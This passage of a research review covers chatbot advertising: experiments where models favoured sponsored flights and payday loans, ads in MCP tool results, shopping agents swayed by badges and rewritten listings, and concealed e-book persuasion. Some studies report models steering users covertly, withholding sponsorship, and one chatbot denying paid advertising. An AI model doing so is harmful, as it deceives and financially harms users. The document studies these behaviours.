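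| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request is about thirty tokens long and almost eliminated the effect. The paper's title credits the table, but the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked nearly as well on its own. The experiment doesn't show what a table would do without that instruction. A beginner looking for running shoes probably doesn't want the cheapest pair, and comfort or durability is harder to put into one short rule. The table can also include only products in the model's input, so it will omit a cheaper flight if the site's software never supplies it.

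GPT-4o still recommended the more expensive flight 26% of the time when the system prompt told it to act only in the customer's interest, compared with 0% when the customer asked for a table. Maier and colleagues conclude that a customer can do more with one sentence than the site can by rewriting its prompt. That comparison is unfair to the site, which could also have told the model to pick the cheapest flight.

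Maier and colleagues did not try the table request with payday loans, and they doubt it would help. Someone in financial distress can't easily shop around, and the harm begins with the recommendation itself. A table of two payday lenders might show which charges less, but whether to borrow from either matters more. The alternatives, such as asking the landlord for more time, aren't products and have no sponsor. The team sees safety training by the model's developer as the only remaining protection, and Claude Opus 4.5's results suggest that a model can learn to refuse.

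### Newer models and other tests

The developers of the leading models in the original study have since released newer ones. No published study appears to have repeated these tests on the latest closed models. The newest model in the replication, Qwen3.6 from April 2026, recommended the more expensive flight in 73% of trials. It also mentioned the sponsor's flight in 95% of the trials where the customer had chosen another airline.

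Models' progress in other areas is a poor guide to whether the newest ones would favour a sponsor. In Wu and colleagues' results, the more advanced Claude and Gemini models favoured customers more than their predecessors did. The more advanced Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favoured customers less, especially richer ones.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tested how a model's recommendation affects a traveller's decision. One model wrote messages for a travel agency, a second played the traveller, and a fixed rule turned the second model's impressions into a decision to accept or reject the offer. Across 143 offers close to the borderline, messages from a model that knew about the agency's commission led to 11 more acceptances than a plain list of facts, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. With a different model as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points. But the plain list contained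 no sales language, so some of the difference may come from ordinary salesmanship, which an agency might use even if every hotel paid the same commission. The models were also small, and none of the travellers were human.

A model can have a conflict of interest without being told to favour a sponsor. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a test in which a user with a job offer asks for research papers from the two employers involved, one of which made the model. The scoring distinguishes a model that only mentions its possible bias from one that admits acting on it. The same distinction matters for advertising, because a chatbot that discloses an airline's sponsorship may still have recommended the wrong flight.

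### Ads that arrive through tools

Advertising can enter a chatbot's answers through outside tools, even if the provider keeps sponsors out of the system prompt. Chatbots increasingly call these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. If a runner asks for shoes, the chatbot might call a shop-search tool and receive a list with a paid item at the top. The list becomes part of the model's input, and the model can repeat, reword or omit any "Sponsored" label on the item.

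*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) searched 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers for advertising in November 2026. It found that 579 of them (0.57%) declared advertising in their descriptions or returned ads when queried, including 226 that returned ads. This count doesn't show how often users encounter ads, since a popular shopping tool counts the same as one that nobody uses. It also excludes servers that require a login.

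Disclosure was poor where ads appeared. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label. The researchers looked for five kinds of disclosure, including the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad, and 42.2% of the ads had none of them. About 65% of the links concealed their destination. Many of the ads changed when the researchers changed a query's topic or only added an intention to buy, but the tool's disclosures stayed the same.

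Many of these ads were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission if the user buys. The operator may have added such a link to a product that would have appeared anyway, in which case payment didn't affect the choice. On about half of the 226 servers, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, so rules that bind only advertising networks wouldn't cover many of these ads. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results include a standard label for each ad, which the chatbot's software could display whatever the model writes. They studied only the tools' responses, and how often chatbots keep a label in their answers hasn't been measured.

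### How shopping agents react to ads

Web pages also bring commercial content into the model's input, especially when an agent shops for the user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had agents choose products from it. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and badges to measure each factor's effect separately. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all old models now.

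A "Sponsored" tag made all three agents less likely to choose a product. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the tag lowered that rate to between 7.9% and 8.9%. An "Overall Pick" badge, which signals the shop's own endorsement, raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%. A shop whose customers are mostly agents would therefore have a reason to sell endorsements instead of labelled ads.

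A better position could outweigh the penalty from a "Sponsored" tag. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its share from 4.5% to about 22%. Adding the tag in the better position would reduce that to about 20%, by the paper's estimates, so the ad would still increase the product's share overall. Telling the agents to ignore position did not eliminate its effect.

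Sellers could also gain by rewriting their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second model revise one description per category, without inventing features. The average gain in market share was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. A seller can try many versions at little expense and keep the one that works.

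More recent work suggests that position matters less if the agent has time to reason. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that agents look at more listings than people do and penalise low-ranked products less. Products in the middle of the list were the most likely to be overlooked, but more reasoning reduced this disadvantage. Simulations that assume a very strong position effect, such as *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), may therefore overstate the harm to shoppers whose agents reason for longer.

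The agents that penalized sponsored products were shopping for a buyer, whereas the flight assistants worked for a booking site. In another 2026 paper by Wadi and Ma, which Pouryousef and colleagues cite, the penalty for a "Sponsored" label weakened when the system prompt named a booking platform as the party the agent worked for. How a model treats advertising therefore seems to depend partly on whom the company writing the prompt tells it to work for.

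### Is the model working as designed?

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the flight study shows only that models follow instructions, which is good for safety. A business needs an assistant that does what it asks, and a shop's assistant may reasonably mention the shop's own brand first. The post also points out that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best and isn't evidence that ChatGPT or any other public chatbot steers its users.

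The last point is correct, because the researchers wrote the sponsor instructions themselves and their results show what a company could do. The point about price is weaker. The schedules were similar and the sponsors were chosen at random, so the more expensive flight had no consistent advantage to justify paying twice as much.

Following instructions explains only part of the results. Models given the same suggestion responded very differently. In one variation, Wu and colleagues kept the sponsor instruction and added that the model should act only in the customer's best interests. A model that simply obeyed would have favoured the customer. Most models shifted in that direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. The payday-loan instruction likewise allowed promotion only for the user's benefit, and no instruction told the models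 to hide a sponsorship.

The objection is strongest for an assistant on a company's own website, where customers expect some salesmanship, and weaker for a general chatbot that people consult as an adviser. In a report described in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a company. The flight assistants that openly recommended a sponsor would meet the second standard, but many did not disclose the sponsorship and so would not.

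That standard is harder to meet when an agent does the buying. A customer who asks a chatbot about flights can at least read its reasons and ask for a table of the options, but may see only the ticket if an agent books the flight.

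## How far chatbots can steer purchases, and whether buyers notice

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, often political ones, and people can report a new opinion without spending any money. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* provides the most detailed evidence on shopping. In January and February 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people in the United States choose an e-book and promoted some of the books, in most cases without telling the participants.

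### The e-book experiment

The participants all read e-books regularly and expected to receive the one they chose. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles costing between $2.99 and $10. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, assigned at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue it received five books, one of them sponsored. The chat groups differed in how the chatbot treated that book:

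- In chat placement, the sponsored book came first but had a neutral description.
- In active persuasion, the researchers told the model to nudge people towards the sponsored book.
- In labelled persuasion, the model had the same goal, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- In concealed persuasion, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

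Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (persuasion rate) | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
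| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Without any promotion, about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance. The flight-booking experiments had no such baseline. By Qiu and Mei's formula, the influence of active persuasion was about 41 percentage points. Of every 80 people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book, about 41 chose a sponsored one.

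Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, while telling the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34 points. Salvi and colleagues say that persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with the search page, but that page had no sales copy, unlike real search ads, which advertisers write to persuade. No group saw persuasive descriptions on an ordinary page, so the experiment doesn't show how much a conversation adds to a well-written ad.

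Concealment halved the influence, from 41 points to 21, but made the steering very hard to notice. About 15% of people in the concealment group suspected bias, compared with 11% or 12% in the groups without persuasion. With active persuasion, 22% of people suspected something, and they named the right books about 80% of the time. Most people who missed the promotion had not suspected any.

All five models could persuade, with rates under active persuasion ranging from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5, though with about 80 people per model the differences could be due to chance. Claude had the highest rate even though it was among the models least willing to recommend an overpriced flight or a payday loan. It may have been more willing to promote a randomly chosen novel because that does a reader little harm. The researchers also told it outright to persuade, whereas they worded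 the flight instruction as a suggestion.

The models were less consistent when they had to hide their aim. Gemini 3 Pro still reached 51%, while DeepSeek v3.2 fell to 29%, too close to 20% to show that it persuaded anyone.

### How the models persuaded

A chatbot can mention several books but give the reader a reason to want only the sponsored one. If a reader asks for a thriller, the chatbot might call the sponsored book gripping, connect it to a novel the reader mentioned earlier, and describe its plot at length. It might then say that another thriller starts slowly and sum up a third as "a crime novel set in Oslo".

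Salvi and colleagues compared how often the models used eleven persuasion techniques for sponsored and unsponsored books. With active persuasion, superlatives and emotional praise were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books, and links to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for unsponsored books, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Demonstrably false praise was rare, and 3 points more common for sponsored books.

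The researchers then looked at which techniques were associated with choosing a sponsored book. Readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose one when the model hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated both alike. The difference was 19 points for describing unsponsored books flatly and 12 points for linking sponsored books to the reader's tastes. Praise showed no significant association, probably because almost every sponsored book received it, leaving little variation to compare.

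These associations do not prove that disparaging the alternatives caused the choices. The researchers randomly assigned the goal of persuading, but the models picked their own techniques during the conversations. If a reader had shown early interest in the sponsored thriller, the model might have been more likely to dismiss the other books, and the reader would probably have chosen the thriller anyway. An experiment could separate the two explanations only by telling some models to hedge and others not to. The measurement is also imperfect. Three language models coded the conversations, and flat description, one of the strongest predictors, was among the techniques on which they agreed least with human coders.

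The concealed version adds some support for the idea that underselling matters. When the models tried to hide their aim, they described the other books almost as fully as the sponsored ones, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. Differences in technique statistically accounted for just over half of the drop in persuasion.

As with other kinds of framing, every sentence may be true, and a person can detect the bias only by comparing how the chatbot treats each book.

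### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone choose again.

| Condition | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% |
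| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The differences in the middle column are small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models actually convinced people, since people who had only given in to pressure would have been quicker to take the money.

The same figures also suggest that most participants didn't care much which book they got. Around two-thirds of them gave up the book for a dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2. A chatbot can steer a choice like this more easily than one that matters to the buyer. The test could also miss a real loss, because a reader who is content with the sponsored thriller might have enjoyed another one more.

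Few people changed their minds when the promotion was explained to them. In the active persuasion group, 26 of 404 people gave up the book and 5 switched the other way. People in the labelled group changed their minds just as often, even though they had known about the promotion from the start. This may be because the explanation presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, making participants feel they ought to reject the book.

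Participants rated their overall experience with the actively persuasive chatbot 4.16 out of 5. The neutral chatbot received the same rating and the search page received 3.85, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the steering.

### Do labels and warnings help?

In the e-book experiment, the persuasion rate was 61.2% without labels and a warning, and 55.5% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. Even a fall of 15 points would have left the rate at 46%, more than twice what chance would produce. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart in separate studies, so a small difference could reflect who signed up.

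The labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, but 60% of the people in that group said they had noticed no bias, even after reading a warning that the chatbot would promote some books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. A reader may know that somebody paid to promote a thriller and still believe the chatbot recommends it because it suits their tastes. The labels also didn't change the sales pitch, and the models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

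An earlier experiment also suggests that awareness gives limited protection. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in the United Kingdom discuss two Haruki Murakami novels with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. They instructed the assistant to favour *Norwegian Wood* for half of the participants and *Kafka on the Shore* for the other half, and not to lie. They also told participants that the assistant worked for an imaginary seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

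When one participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels, the assistant acknowledged that *Kafka on the Shore* was the closer match. It then praised the participant's openness to new genres and gave that as a reason to read *Norwegian Wood*. Across the experiment, the share of people choosing a given novel differed by 36 percentage points depending on which novel the assistant favoured.

About 61% of participants correctly said that the assistant was trying to influence them, far more than in the e-book experiment. They had heard about the seller's interest and could earn £2 for answering correctly, and some may have guessed. The steering still had a significant effect on people who noticed it, though the effect seemed somewhat weaker.

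The 36 points in Werner and colleagues' study are not directly comparable with the 41 points in the e-book experiment. Their study had no neutral assistant, so the 36 points combine a push towards one novel with a push towards the other. If the two were equally strong, each moved about 18% of people. The choice in their study was also hypothetical, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied how people react to ads in more ordinary chats, such as requests for a meal plan or a cover letter. They published a later version in 2025 as *Ads That Talk Back*. Their 179 participants in the United States thought they were assessing a chatbot's personality. Each used one of three versions: one without ads, one that promoted products in its answers, or one that did so and also showed a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner. Each version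 ran on either GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30 people.

The chatbot mentioned advertised products about eight times per conversation. Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in an answer and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers seem better sourced.

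Only about half of the people who had the "Sponsored" link noticed it. Between two and four people clicked on it, depending on the passage or version of the study. Many more asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to remove them. When one participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no.

Participants rated the chatbot before the survey mentioned advertising. They scored GPT-4o with unlabelled ads highest for helpfulness, credibility, relevance and convincingness, above GPT-4o with no ads. Labelling the ads lowered its scores on every measure, although participants still found it more helpful and credible than the ad-free version. Participants in the group with unlabelled GPT-4o ads were also about 19% more likely to view products favourably than those in the other groups. Each group had only 30 people, so these differences are rough estimates.

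Opinions became more negative once the survey asked about advertising. Participants called ads in chatbot answers intrusive and manipulative, and some who had by then noticed them felt tricked. But the survey had just asked whether the chatbot was trying to manipulate them, which may have prompted these criticisms. The replies also concerned chatbot advertising in general, and some came from people who had seen no ads. They show that people dislike the practice when they think about it, but not that the same people later rated the same chatbot answers lower.

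Tang and colleagues measured opinions rather than purchases. Together with the e-book experiment, their study suggests that a label affects what people think of a chatbot more than what they choose. Consistent with this, the judges in Ai and colleagues' study preferred a different position for an ad when it was labelled. All of these labels applied to promotion inside an answer. A label on a separate ad is easier to act on, because the reader can skip the whole box and still use the answer.

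### Clicks and sales outside the laboratory

The available figures show fairly low click rates for ChatGPT's separate ads. Similarweb, which sells measurements of these ads, estimates a rate of 0.50% in the United States, according to PPC Land's *Similarweb opens AI ad data*. DesignRush's *What ChatGPT Ads Could Mean for Google Search Budgets* gives Similarweb's figure for the first quarter of 2026 as 0.68%, about twice the average for display ads such as website banners. Similarweb also found rates above 1% in four markets outside the United States, according to Southern (2026), *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S*.

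One brand's ads in ChatGPT had a click rate of 0.91% in early 2026, compared with a benchmark of 6.4% for Google search in the same sector, according to Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’*. People who type "running shoes size 9" into a search engine expect to click on something, whereas ChatGPT's users often have their answer before they see the ad.

Sales have been weak as well. In November, *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* (Southern, 2026) reported that a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought US advertisers only a fraction of the revenue of a visit from paid search, and that most advertisers saw no sales from ChatGPT ad visits. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that advertisers paid between $3 and $22 per click. If one click in fifty led to a sale, each sale would cost between $150 and $1,100 in advertising, which is far too much to spend on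 selling a pair of running shoes.

Results from individual campaigns are similar, though they are little more than anecdotes. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* describes an advertiser who got 60 clicks in June at about $7 each and no interested buyers. In Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads*, a marketing agency says it paid $2,550 for each potential customer, but that its sample was small. Both cases date from before or around August, when OpenAI improved its targeting, so they may understate how well the ads work now. The growth in OpenAI's ad revenue since then shows that advertisers have kept buying, although some may still be experimenting.

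The most favourable figure comes from Criteo, an advertising company that sells space in ChatGPT. It studied 500 US retailers and said that visitors from ChatGPT were 1.5 times as likely to buy as visitors from other sources. Criteo released the study in February 2026, the month the ads launched, so most of those visitors had probably followed ordinary links rather than ads. People who click through from a chatbot may also have already made up their minds, so the higher rate doesn't show that the chatbot persuaded them.

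Counting clicks can miss part of a chatbot's influence, because people may look up a brand later. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed volunteers who shared both their browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a chatbot recommended a brand that the user had not recently searched for or visited, they compared the user's activity in the following week with that in earlier weeks.

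| Action within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited a page for the brand at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Searches for a recommended brand rose by about 4 percentage points. They rose by less than 2 points when the chatbot only mentioned a brand in passing, and by less than 1 point for competing brands the answer left out. These smaller increases make it unlikely that people were simply shopping more that week. But some may have already become interested in the brand during the conversation, before the chatbot recommended it.

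No one paid for the recommendations, and Iannelli and Ai could not see purchases. They work for Scrunch AI, which runs the panel commercially and keeps the panel's size secret, and they have an interest in showing that chatbot recommendations matter. Still, the study suggests why a brand would want to appear in the answer. A recommendation can send people to a search engine, and the brand would then record the visit as coming from Google.

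The low click rates are consistent with the e-book experiment. Everyone in the experiment had come to choose a book, and the sales pitch was part of the advice they had asked for. ChatGPT shows ads separately from its answers, which don't promote the advertised products. If separate ads continue to produce few sales, advertisers will have more reason to ask for influence over the answers.

### From e-books to other purchases

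The e-book experiment probably overstates how easily a chatbot could steer an expensive purchase. A novel is cheap, hard to judge in advance and rarely a serious mistake. Someone spending $1,400 on a flight is more likely to compare prices elsewhere, whereas the researchers asked participants not to look up the books. Even if a chatbot had a weaker effect on flight purchases, it could still do more harm, because each person it misled would lose far more money.

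Random sponsorship could bias the result in either direction. A real advertiser would target readers who already like thrillers, and the model would have better arguments to offer them. But more of those readers would have bought the thriller anyway, so a higher persuasion rate would not necessarily mean more influence. The experiment also lasted only one short session. Over months of use, people might come to trust the chatbot more, or notice it favouring sponsors and stop listening.

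None of the major providers that Qiu and Mei reviewed says it uses this kind of persuasion. The e-book results therefore show what current methods could do if a company chose to use them. They apply more directly to a shop's own assistant than to ChatGPT as OpenAI describes it.

Trials in real shops could show how much of the effect remains when people spend their own money. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI sales agent across 100 websites. The main measure is revenue per visitor after refunds and cancellations, which excludes sales that buyers soon regret and reverse. The measure also includes visitors who never open the chat, so the agent isn't credited with sales merely because people who were already keen to buy chose to use it.

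Higher sales would not show whether buyers were better off. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers randomised experiments at an online retailer, the largest with up to 13 million subjects, but even these could not separate the effect of informing customers from the effect of persuading them. A sale counts the same whether a runner bought a better shoe because the chatbot explained the options or a worse one because it disparaged the alternatives.

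## What makes a conversation persuasive, and what happens below awareness

Researchers who study what makes a conversation persuasive usually measure opinions rather than sales, because they can ask thousands of people the same question and change one feature of the conversation at a time.

### Facts, and training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes three such experiments. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models argued for an assigned side, and participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. When the models' only instruction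 was to be as persuasive as possible, the effect was 8.3 points.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with leading companies' models | 0.6 |
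| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Facts worked better than psychological technique. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the researchers varied the instructions, not the number of claims, so part of that increase may be due to something else, such as an air of expertise.

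To make the chatbot more persuasive, the team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o that is far more expensive to run. A provider could presumably train the predictor on purchases instead of opinions, and the chatbot would then send the replies predicted to sell more, without needing a sponsor instruction.

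Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used a web-searching model to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% as more accurate than not. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. OpenAI had changed the later stages of the model's training, apparently without making it larger, so a routine update can make a chatbot more persuasive even if nobody is trying to sell anything.

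The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply many facts may run out of accurate ones. In the e-book experiment, false praise was rare, perhaps because a novel offers few facts to get wrong. A chatbot can get much more wrong about a running shoe, including its weight, its type of foam and the research on injuries.

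### What the persuader knows about the listener

Personal data add less to a chatbot's persuasiveness than many people fear. The best-known evidence that they help comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a social or political question with another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

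With these data, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no data. This means GPT-4 was ahead 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the data, it had no clear lead over humans. The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without them, but this was based on a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) put that advantage at 49% in the odds, with a margin of error from a 3% loss to a 128% gain, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

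Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect, which their study had enough participants to detect. They gave models the listener's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on demographic and political details. These methods increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and none increased it by more than 1 point.

Results from experiments involving money and products are also mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* covers consumer marketing as well as politics and health. It found that messages ChatGPT wrote to match a person's psychological traits could shape attitudes and intended behaviour,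 though people who intend to buy something may not do so.

All these experiments measure the effect of extra data, but shoppers already reveal a lot in conversation. A runner who mentions a sore knee, for example, has given the chatbot the most useful fact for selling a cushioned shoe. In the e-book experiment, the models linked sponsored books to tastes that readers had just described. The small gain from demographic data in politics therefore doesn't show that tailoring is weak in shopping.

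### Chatbots against paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured decisions instead of opinions. They paid 888 people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software assigned the persuader to push the right or wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

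| Share of answers that followed the persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| When pushing the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When pushing the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy fell to 62% when humans argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did. Some of Claude's advantage may come from effort rather than skill, since it wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14. It also used more absolute words, such as "completely", which was associated with more successful persuasion. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall.

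Most other comparisons have also found neither models nor humans clearly more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and humans was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations, but the results varied much more between studies than chance would explain. The quiz was the only one of the twelve comparisons that measured behaviour, and none measured purchases. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is weak evidence about the latest ones.

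A chatbot would only need to match human sales staff to be useful to an advertiser. A shoe company can't afford to have a salesperson talk to everyone who asks about running shoes, but a chatbot already talks to them. If the chatbot sold as well as a person, the company could use personal selling for products that are too cheap to justify it today.

### True facts, selectively presented

Amir Tohidi, Samar Haider and Duncan Watts tested the effect of framing alone in 2025. They used language models to write articles that were equally accurate but stressed different facts, and the articles significantly shifted readers' attitudes to policies and their emotional responses, according to Qiu and Mei. In a related experiment, *Falsehoods offer no persuasive advantage over selective facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) compared positive and negative articles that used selected facts, exaggerations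 or fabrications. Lying was no more persuasive than selecting facts. A sponsor therefore has little reason to risk a false claim if carefully chosen true ones work as well.

Framing can also affect people's interest in buying a product, even without a sponsor. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found that language models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in about 26% of cases. The researchers also had 70 people read either product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that those who read the reviews said they would buy the product 52% of the time, compared with 84% for those who read the summaries. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about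 62%.

This was a small test with imaginary purchases, and the researchers had picked reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions. But *Soft Deception by Design* found a similar tendency in AI summaries of real hotel reviews. The summaries were more positive than the reviews, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

### Trust over repeated use

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how people's view of a chatbot changes over five days. Each day, the 992 participants talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

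With all three versions, participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.15 points on the rating scale. They also rated it as more competent and useful and became more willing to follow its advice. Memory and profiles made no difference to how close participants felt, and those using either personalised version were less willing to follow advice at the start. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

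The experiment had no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, so some of the daily rise may come from people getting used to the questions. About one in ten people dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less. The main worry about advertising in companion chatbots is that trust built up in conversations about a difficult marriage, for example, might carry over to a recommendation for a mattress. This experiment didn't test that, because the chatbot had nothing to sell.

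A longer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), did test hidden persuasion. Some of its about 3,200 participants used an assistant that quietly argued for one side of the debate on universal basic income, and their views hardly changed. The researchers also looked separately at people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject shortly before the final survey, which suggests that many chats offered none.

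This comes close to the slow preference shaping that Qiu and Mei describe, in which an assistant keeps mentioning Brand A for a year. It is a reason to doubt that such a campaign would work, but the subject was politics, and running shoes may be different. It would be easier for an assistant to bring up Brand A with someone who often asks about running, and most people probably care less about their brand of shoe than about how the state spends its money.

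### Stimuli that people cannot perceive

The popular idea of subliminal advertising goes back to 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary announced an experiment in a New Jersey cinema. He said he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. He never published the data, and in 1962 he admitted to *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little to draw conclusions from. Researchers now regard the experiment as a hoax.

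In 2006, Johan Karremans and two colleagues published two experiments, with 61 and 105 participants, testing whether a brand name flashed too briefly to notice could affect people's choice of drink. Participants searched strings of capital letters for a small "b". Between the strings, the screen repeatedly showed the name of the iced tea Lipton Ice for 23 thousandths of a second. A control group was shown a meaningless string instead. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. The hidden name made people more likely to choose the iced tea, but only if they were thirsty.

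Later work found further limits on the effect. In 2011 Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues found it in thirsty people only when they didn't already drink the brand out of habit, and in 2013 they found that warning people about hidden ads weakened it. A 1996 review by Charles Trappey combined 23 studies of subliminal advertising and consumer choice and found an average correlation of about 0.06, which means the hidden stimulus accounts for roughly 0.3% of the variation in what people choose. A flashed brand name can apparently influence which of two drinks an already thirsty person chooses a few minutes later, but these experiments don't show that it can create thirst or a lasting taste for the brand.

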